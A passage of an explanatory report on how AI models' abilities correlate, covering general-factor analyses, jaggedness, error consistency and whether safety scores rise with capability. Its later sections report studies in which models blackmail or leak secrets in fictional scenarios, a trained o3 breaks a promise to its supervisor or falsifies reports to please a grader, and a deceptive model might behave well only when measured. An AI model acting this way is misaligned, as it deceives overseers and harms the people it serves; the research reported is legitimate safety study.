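| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is hard to interpret because the last figure comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, which removed any real link between the benchmarks, and the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. This would happen more often with four models. The 64% could therefore come from a weaker general factor, no general factor at all, or one odd model. Krakauer also says that four models are too few to test.

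The evidence for a smaller decline is better. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He thinks this reflects a real divergence between companies, since little general progress can happen within six months.

But the second period lasted 13 months, long enough for a good deal of progress, which would have made the first component's share look larger. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, leaving the later models less room to differ in overall ability. This would lower the share even if no company specialised. Seven models is also a small sample.

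Other results suggest that the general factor remains strong. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, instead of splitting them into periods, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance on the four benchmarks. Its share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Zhu's 79% comes from a larger and more recent set of models. Because these figures combine models from a wide range of dates, they could obscure some divergence among the newest ones, but they are hard to reconcile with a collapse of the general factor.

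Krakauer attaches most importance to a change in what the general factor measures. The weights of the first component can be pictured as an arrow in five dimensions, which turned by 6.4 degrees when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was added to the five-benchmark analysis. He takes this as a sign that models are leaving routine procedures to tools such as code interpreters. But this is a small turn, so the new weights would give nearly the same scores as the old ones. The benchmarks were also designed for models working without tools, so tools are an unlikely explanation for the change.

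### What remains after the general factor

Subtracting the first component from each score leaves the strengths and weaknesses that it doesn't explain. In Krakauer's data, these fall into two groups, which he calls reasoning (competition maths and graduate science) and execution (school word problems and coding). MMLU belongs to neither. Models that do better at execution than the first component predicts tend to do worse than it predicts at reasoning.

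| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation after removing the general factor | Correlation after removing only the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths and graduate science | +0.59 | +0.86 |
| School word problems and coding | +0.53 | +0.90 |
| School word problems and graduate science | −0.80 | +0.47 |

Part of this trade-off comes from the method. The first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. What remains then has to add up to about zero. If a pupil's marks are above her own average in one subject, they must be below it in another. For k equally variable leftovers that always add up to zero, with an average correlation r:

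k + k(k − 1)r = 0, so r = −1 / (k − 1)

With five benchmarks the average has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The average therefore isn't evidence that one ability costs another.

The grouping is more informative, because the method doesn't determine which pairs will be positive. The strong negative link between school word problems and graduate science appeared in both periods that had enough models to check, but the link between competition maths and graduate science fell from +0.92 in the second period to +0.13 in the third. Models that were good at word problems for their date were usually good at graduate science too, as the last column of the table shows. So the trade-off is only in relative strengths, and there is no sign that companies had to give up one ability to improve the other.

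Epoch AI found a different second component in its wider set of benchmarks. Doing well at using a computer, simulated office work and the factory-building game Factorio raises a model's score on this component, while doing well at understanding video and very hard mathematics lowers it. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

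The component is barely larger than chance would produce. But it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding and long practical tasks, and it suggests that a company's priorities can shape a model's relative strengths without changing its overall rank much.

Researchers also disagree about how many further factors there are. Zhu cites one study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors are large enough to keep, so Zhu instead predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others. The results suggest that a single average loses only a little information. For the tests of professional work, a model's average on the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81%. With another prediction method, the single average did better.

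### Uneven abilities and uneven growth

AI models can show a strong general factor and still have very uneven abilities, because correlations don't depend on how hard each test is or how fast scores on it are rising. If every model in the invented table scored 40 points more in history, the correlations would be the same, but every model would be far better at history than at maths. Dividing all the coding scores by ten would also leave the correlations unchanged, but going from model A to model E would then add 40 points in maths and only 3 in coding.

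The abilities of AI models grow at different rates. In Krakauer's data, scores on competition maths rose by about 34 percentage points a year and scores on MMLU by 9, yet the two tests have nearly the same weight in the first component.

Researchers call a model's profile jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ greatly from a person's. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 or earlier on parts of a standard IQ test. Most scored above the 98th percentile of people on vocabulary and short-term memory, and below the 1st on visual puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the visual part, at the 10th percentile.

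Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote harder tests and used them on six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. One test presented the same algebra problems in words and as pictures of balanced scales. The models came close to mastering the written version, but their scores on the pictures rose much more slowly. They improved least at spotting what was missing from a picture. The researchers suggest that more data and computing power may not be enough to fix such weaknesses, but acknowledge that the models may have had too little visual training.

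Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat newer models. In one test, the player searches a grid of boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with only pictures of the grid, and 0.99 with pictures and a written description that added no information. People did about equally well either way.

Another of their tests was a set of picture puzzles that involve working out the missing piece of a pattern. Models' scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from about ten models, but a few tests with correlations this low would noticeably weaken the general factor.

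Different models can have similar strengths and weaknesses. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, estimated 18 abilities for each of six AI systems. They rated how much of each ability a question demands, then estimated each system's ability from the level of demand at which it started to fail. The scores varied more between abilities than between families of models. A general factor is based only on differences between models, so it would not reflect any weakness that they all share.

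Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure of unevenness. For each task i, they work out how far a model is from the human average:

zᵢ = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores, which are capped at 3 in either direction. The worked example uses two Gemini models and two tasks.

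| Model | Maths | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 75% of the visual puzzles, against a human average of 64%, which suggests that the very low scores of 2024 were not a lasting limit. It is better and more even than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the evenness partly reflects the limits of the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 13.2 out of 15 in maths, so its maths z-score could rise by only about 0.5, while its visual z-score could rise by about 2.6. Because of the cap, a model that beat people by more than three standard deviations on every task would have a jaggedness of zero, however uneven it was beyond that point. A falling jaggedness index is therefore good evidence that a model's weak spots relative to people are disappearing, but poor evidence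 that its abilities are converging on one level.

### Whether training one ability improves the others

Maths and coding scores could rise together because learning maths helps with coding, or because companies train their models on both. The correlation would look the same either way. To find out whether one ability carries over to another, researchers have to train a model on one subject and test it on others.

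*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 models that were strong at maths and found that only some had also improved in other areas. The training method seemed to matter, since models that learned maths by reinforcement learning usually improved elsewhere too, while those that learned by imitating worked solutions usually did not. An experiment that trained models only on maths gave the same result.

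Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on one of four subjects: maths, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of them improved its maths. Science improved somewhat after training on other subjects, but logic and puzzles improved mainly when the model practised them directly. Correlations between benchmark scores cannot show this asymmetry, because a correlation is the same in both directions.

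The gains in maths might be specific to this model, which may have learned a lot of maths before the experiment began and needed only a little practice of any kind to use it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of such transfer as still "actively debated". For now, a company can't rely on extra maths training to make a model better at logic, even though the models that are best at maths are usually among the best at logic too.

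## How consistency, honesty and safety change with capability

It is harder to tell whether models become more consistent, honest and safe as they become more capable than whether they get better at maths, because capability also affects the test results in misleading ways. A model can fail an honesty test because it doesn't know the facts, or pass a safety test because it isn't capable enough to do harm.

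### Two ways of being wrong

Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy are biased. Scales that are right on average but give a different reading each time have variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the errors of AI models in the same way:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose four models each answer the same four-option question ten times, and the right answer is A. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest. An answer's error is its squared distance from the right answer, which is 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. A model's typical answer is the average of its ten answers. Bias² is the squared distance between the typical answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and the typical one.

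| Model | Times it chose A, B, C, D | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Torn | 4, 6, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Scattered | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Nearly right | 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

For example, the torn model's typical answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so its bias² is 0.6² + 0.6², or 0.72. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistent answers, calculated as variance divided by error. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all questions by the total error. The torn and scattered models are right equally often, but the scattered one makes less predictable mistakes. The paper's main results use a logarithmic version of this split between bias and variance, and the squared version gave similar patterns.

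### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general exam questions (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software, and said how they would respond to being switched off or retrained. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. For the science and exam questions, they prefaced each question with one of ten sets of worked examples and took three answers with each set. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options almost every time, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

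They also let the commercial models give a probability for each option instead of picking one. A model that is consistently unsure could then give the same probabilities every time, which would count as no variance. Errors were still inconsistent, so the models' confidence must have changed between attempts.

Across all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models also tend to reason longest about the hardest questions, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question were much less consistent than those with less, but about as accurate, so this effect differs from the loss of accuracy caused by overthinking.

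*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that arguing at length might lead anyone, not just a model, to more varied answers. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. This explanation seems possible, and the experiment can't rule it out.

There is also direct evidence that extra reasoning doesn't cause the inconsistency. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps an attempt runs unusually long because the model has lost track of the problem. In that case, more thinking time would not make a model less consistent, but an unusually long answer would still be a good reason to ask again.

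Averaging several answers to the same question can reduce a model's error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and doesn't change the bias. For the scattered model in the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.08 and the error from 1.2 to 0.56. The stubborn model's error would stay the same. The method is also of little use when an AI agent takes an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, because the agent can't repeat the action and average the results.

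### Whether larger models are more consistent

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size on Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They sorted the exam questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest exam questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

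Error-incoherence can rise even when a model's answers vary less. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster with size than variance did, so variance made up a growing share of the error even though both fell. For example, if bias² falls from 0.6 to 0.06 while variance falls from 0.4 to 0.08, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 57%, although variance is only a fifth of what it was.

Part of the rise may come from how error-incoherence is calculated. If a model only ever picks one of the wrong options on a question, its error-incoherence there equals its accuracy, as in the examples of the torn and nearly right models. Its error-incoherence must therefore rise when it goes from always wrong to sometimes right. Easy questions could show the opposite trend because a large model gets most of them right every time, and the few errors left may come from fixed misconceptions or mistakes in the answer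 key. This would explain both trends without any change in how consistently the models reason. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

Hägele and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they trained small networks to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. A simple program moved downhill from thousands of starting points, and the networks learned to predict its next step from its current position. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias measured how far the centre of the finishing points was from the right place, and variance measured how spread out they were. As the networks grew from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

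That inference is open to doubt, because nothing suggests that the smallest networks had a different goal. They may have finished in the wrong place because they were bad at following the slope. The blogger RobertM makes this objection in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, and distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a different inclination. Only the second kind resembles the bias of an AI system with goals of its own.

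The idea behind the paper comes from a 2023 survey by one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, famous people and organisations. A second group ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a third ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single consistent set of goals explains what they do. In every category, the more intelligent an entity seemed to the second group, the less coherent it seemed to the third.

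The survey had only 15 participants. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that they were Sohl-Dickstein's friends and expresses doubt that the results support his conclusions. The survey question also combined two meanings of coherence, having one simple goal and not working against oneself. A thermostat has one simple goal and Google does not, but a company with many goals may pursue them all efficiently. The second meaning matters more for what an intelligent system could achieve.

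### Whether inconsistent errors are reassuring

Hägele and colleagues argue that if a very capable AI's errors are mostly inconsistent, its failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the common fear of a system pursuing a goal its developers never intended. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, so the reactor melts down.

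RobertM's main objection is that the share of a model's error due to inconsistency doesn't show how inconsistent the model is. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is inconsistency, yet it does nearly everything right, so it could be extremely effective at whatever it was trying to do. The nearly right model in the table is a less extreme example. It has the highest error-incoherence of the four, but its answers vary much less than those of the torn or scattered models.

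One of the paper's authors replied that such a model would still be safer than one with consistent errors. If it did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would probably differ from one occasion to the next, so many copies would find it harder to work towards the same bad end. But this assumes that the model behaves the same way elsewhere as it does in the test. A deceptive model that behaves well whenever someone is measuring it would make few errors of either kind in the test. The author also replied that deception counts as bias, but this is true only once the model acts on it.

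The authors accepted other criticisms. One author said that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency", and another apologised for a hastily written blog post. They revised the post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still think that measured trends are a better guide to very powerful systems than thought experiments. But the direction of the trend depends on how hard the questions are and which family of models answers them, which makes their argument less persuasive.

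### Which safety scores rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether tests of honesty, ethics and safety measure anything beyond general capability. If they don't, a company could train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the results on each safety benchmark. Rank correlation doesn't depend on the units of capability. They reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

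| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability | As capability rose |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | +0.82 | Better |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.81 | Better |
| Giving the answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | +0.79 | Better |
| Coping with typos and misleading rewording (AdvGLUE) | +0.66 | Better |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | +0.33 | Little change |
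| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | +0.29 | Little change |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 | Slightly worse |
| Avoiding harm in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 | Worse |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 | Worse |
| Lacking knowledge that is useful for making weapons or hacking (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 | Worse |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. The tests of moral judgement and misconceptions were at least as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability benchmarks, which aren't considered measures of safety. Two of those benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other.

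Most of these benchmarks gave similar results when training compute was used in place of capability scores. Among the 21 models with known or estimated compute, the correlation with compute was 0.83 for avoiding misconceptions and −0.67 for sycophancy. The pattern is therefore less likely to come from the choice of capability benchmarks. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have changed how they train models a great deal since.

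### Knowing what is right and doing it

Much of the table makes sense if we separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what most people would consider wrong. A clever con artist would do well on it, because someone can know that a lie is wrong and still tell it. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test are closer to measuring behaviour, and the more capable models did worse on them.

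A statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely gives the wrong directions is honest but not truthful. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions on subjects that people often get wrong. A model with more knowledge will answer more of them correctly even if it is no more honest. The strong correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability is therefore good evidence that larger models have more knowledge, but weak evidence that they are more honest.

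Sycophancy is better evidence about honesty, because a model may repeat the user's opinion even when it could have worked out the right answer. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −0.66, among base models, which haven't been trained as chat assistants, so the tendency of people to reward agreement during that training probably isn't the whole explanation. Better predictors may also be better at noticing what the user thinks, and may then predict agreement because people often agree with each other in ordinary text.

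Ability can distort tests of behaviour too. AgentHarm gives AI agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same credit for safety as one that refuses. More capable models could therefore look more dangerous on this test without being more willing to do harm. Whether a model is unwilling or unable to do harm matters more for predicting what a stronger version would do than for estimating how much damage the model might do today, since a failed fraud does no damage.

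A model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology, unless its developer removes that knowledge. The negative correlation for weapons knowledge measures what a malicious user could get from a model, and it would appear even if every model were well-meaning.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a form of honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge, and whether it improves with capability depends on how it is measured.

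The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Ren and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. The score adds together two different things. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is how often it is right at that level of confidence, then for its chosen answer:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

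Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model always gives a confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time, while another always gives 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But the second part is 0.21 for the less accurate model and 0.05 for the more accurate one, so the more accurate model gets a better score even though it is no better calibrated.

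When Ren and colleagues used only the first part, the correlation with accuracy fell to 0.20 for chat models and almost zero for base models. Training had a clearer effect, with calibration error averaging 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models. A model can evidently become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. Developers may also be able to fix poor calibration directly, instead of waiting for larger models.

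### How much depends on the choice of models

A correlation across 26 models may not hold for the next 26. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They placed AI models in fictional situations where the model could blackmail someone or leak confidential information, and recorded 100 decisions by each. The safety score is the share of decisions in which the model did neither. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. They measured capability by averaging each model's standardised results on MMLU and GPQA.

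| Models | Correlation between capability and safety |
|---|---|
| 21 models released in 2024 and 2025 | −0.45 |
| 19 models added later | +0.07 |
| 40 models together | −0.16 |

A higher score means safer behaviour, so the first figure suggests that more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak. The added models showed almost no relationship, and the combined figure is too small to mean much. The numbers are too uncertain to show that the link between capability and bad behaviour has disappeared in newer models. The 95% range runs from about −0.85 to +0.09 for the original models and from −0.54 to +0.22 for all 40. Both ranges include zero. The range for the change between them, −0.25 to +0.78, also includes zero, so the link may not have changed.

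A small sample had already misled the researchers once. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of AI agents at work and judge whether the agents behaved unsafely. The correlation between avoiding harmful tasks and correctly clearing harmless records was −0.64, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

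R-Judge also shows how the scoring rule can create a link with capability. Its usual score, F1, combines two rates: how many of the unsafe records a model catches, and how many of its warnings are correct. A model that calls everything unsafe catches every unsafe record. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, it gets:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. F1 correlated with MMLU scores at +0.76, but the share of harmless records a model correctly cleared correlated at only +0.16. A developer could therefore conclude that vigilance does or doesn't improve with capability, depending on which measure they use.

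### Differences between companies

If the most capable models come from careful companies, capability will appear to produce safety. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation separately for each of the six companies with at least four models. They also measured resistance to jailbreaks, using 50 forbidden requests disguised in three ways.

| Company | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
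|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

More capable models were safer at Anthropic and OpenAI and less safe at Mistral. At Alibaba, they were better at resisting jailbreaks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks. Any single correlation is weak evidence, because four models in random order would give a correlation of exactly −1.00 one time in 24. But the differences between companies make a general law that intelligence makes models safer or more dangerous unlikely. After Wang and colleagues controlled for capability, the company that made a model still accounted for about a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

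Across all the models, resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of +0.08 with capability in the original group and +0.34 in the expanded one. In 2024, Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for jailbreaks. The two projects used different prompts and models, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, we might expect the sign to change if companies had begun to put more effort into protecting their best models, and the change would be odd if intelligence itself determined the result.

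Even the figures for a single company don't isolate the effect of capability. Anthropic's later models, for example, have also had different safety training. Tracking one model as it improved would give a cleaner comparison.

### One model at four stages of training

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came close to this by studying four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. During such a run, a program called a grader scores the model's work. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will score highly.

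It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to satisfy the grader or the developers, because a good grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers could have told the model that the grader rewarded something else, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. When they tried a similar approach, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code the way users were said to prefer.

They therefore changed what the model had learned. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and trained a copy of the model on them. A second copy learned the reverse. If the two copies then wrote code differently, the direction of the difference showed whose preference the model followed. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better. For a style *f*, the measure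 is:

gap = log-odds of *f* when the grader prefers it − log-odds of *f* when the other party does

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, though it was less reliable for the version trained to please users.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during o3's training, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The growth was clear on some tests but uncertain on others. The gaps in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The researchers found that the growth wasn't explained by later versions absorbing the fake documents better or having more time to recall them.

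In a more serious test than the one with quotation marks, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
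| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it had learned the opposite. Either version could therefore score as more honest on an ordinary honesty test, depending on which behavior they expected the test to reward. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report to a regulator.

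Comparing versions of o3 from a single training run gives better evidence about disposition than a correlation across companies. It doesn't show the effect of size, which didn't change. It also can't separate the effect of capability from that of the training, which made o3 more capable but also rewarded it for pleasing a grader. An experiment with gpt-oss-120b suggests that the rewards have an effect of their own. Training it specifically to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. A model that became equally capable through a different kind of training might not adapt as much to what a grader prefers.

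## What cannot be answered without a theory of how intelligence works

When abilities rise together in people or AI models, the cause could be one shared ability, many overlapping ones or, in the case of the models, the way developers train them. These explanations fit existing test scores about equally well, but they imply different results at a larger scale or after a change in training.

### One cause or many

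Spearman believed that mental tests correlate because they all draw on a single capacity, which he thought of as mental energy, according to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without a single shared capacity. In his theory, summarised in *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

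Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, so that being good at one tells us nothing about being good at another. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 50. Any process in the first test has a one in two chance of being in the second, so the two tests share about 25. If each process has a variance of 1, then:

- variance of each score = 50
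- covariance of the two scores = 25
- correlation = 25 / 50 = 0.5

With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for about 55% of the variation. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60%, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The example therefore produces a general factor of realistic size even though it has no general process.

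The factor would still measure something close to a person's total across all 100 processes, because each process counts about equally over many tests. That total results from how good the separate processes are, whereas Spearman's g is a cause of good performance.

*g a statistical myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who defends Thomson's argument but doesn't regard thousands of independent abilities as a serious account of thought. According to the post, the argument would be more convincing with a believable rival theory that fits the data and contains nothing like g. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who claims to have explained intelligence. But Thomson's example shows, without having to explain intelligence, that positive correlations don't establish a single cause.

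The two theories can imply different plateaus. Suppose a tenfold increase in size improves every process by one point, so each test gains 50 points. If 20 of the 100 processes stop improving at some larger size, a typical test will still gain 40 points. If Spearman is right and the single capacity stops improving, every test will lose that source of growth at once. The correlations we measure today could be the same under either theory.

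Narrower tests might separate the theories. In the example, tests that draw on only 10 processes share one on average, so their correlation falls to 0.1. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that, in a sampling theory, the correlations would vanish if every test measured exactly one thing, but that such tests appear impossible to make.

Psychologists have also proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading then enlarges the vocabulary. Process overlap theory, a newer theory related to Thomson's, holds that tests share some general processes, such as controlling attention, and also use others specific to one kind of task.

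### What happens to a skill nobody trains

Epoch AI describes a similar pair of possibilities for AI models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. A rich company's models would then beat a poor company's at everything, and scores would correlate strongly across tasks even though the abilities had nothing in common.

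Since benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, a better test is a skill that developers have not worked on.

| Why abilities correlate | What happens to an untrained skill as other skills improve |
|---|---|
| One shared ability (the deep world) | It improves along with them |
| Tests sample overlapping processes | It improves as far as it uses processes that the training improved |
| Abilities help each other develop | It improves if the skills that feed it have improved |
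| Developers pay for each ability (the contingent world) | It stays where it was |

The history of AI includes examples of both worlds. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could only play Go. A few years later, language models trained only to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI treats Claude's relative strength at practical computer tasks as slight evidence for the contingent world. It regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though a company might also buy such data because it improves many skills at once.

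When researchers trained a model on one subject and tested it on others, its maths improved whatever it had practised, while its logic improved mainly with direct practice. Overlapping processes could explain this more easily than a single shared ability or no shared ability.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that could not have leaked into their training data, and checking whether generally more capable models score higher. But outsiders don't know what the models have seen. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 looks like evidence for the deep world, but we can't tell how much it had practiced similar games. Researchers who train their own models could avoid this problem by removing every example of a chosen skill from the data, though probably only with models much smaller than the leading ones. A separate problem is that tests the best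 models fail attract more attention, which makes models look less general than they are.

The answer affects how long progress can last. In a deep world, a company could improve skills it had never thought about. AI could still become good at nearly everything in a contingent world, but only while developers could afford to work on each skill.

### What theory can already calculate

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mathematical theory of how networks learn, called learning mechanics, is starting to form. Researchers can inspect every number in a network and every step of its training, but networks are difficult to understand because so many parts interact.

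One thing the theory explains is how steep a valley training can settle in. Training reduces a network's error in small steps, rather like walking downhill. If the network is at distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature s, and the learning rate is η, one step takes it to:

x(1 − ηs)

If the curvature s is greater than 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started. When researchers use all the data for every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising. The overshooting pushes the network towards regions of lower curvature.

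Results like this concern the course of training and don't predict which skills a network will end up with, but some help with questions about scale. If the network is set up suitably, the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider, so an experimenter can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. If a wide network still did worse, as the widest ones did in the analogy experiment, a badly chosen learning rate would be a less likely explanation.

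Poor settings can also create a false minimum. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters using many settings. Only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result for the smallest models, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. An experimenter who tries only a few settings will therefore tend to underrate small models. The scaling law could not be seen with 4 settings at each size but was accurate with 256.

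Simon and colleagues also describe the Discretization Hypothesis, a belief among many theorists that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one. Weather forecasters make a similar approximation when they divide the sky into boxes, where smaller boxes give a better forecast but take longer to compute. If the hypothesis is right, a smaller network saves resources but has no general advantage that developers couldn't get some other way, so intelligence should not inevitably peak at a certain size. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or stated it precisely, but Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted by a general benefit of limited size that nothing else can provide. The idea that minds with limited capacity find better abstractions predicts such a benefit.

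### Two derivations of the power laws

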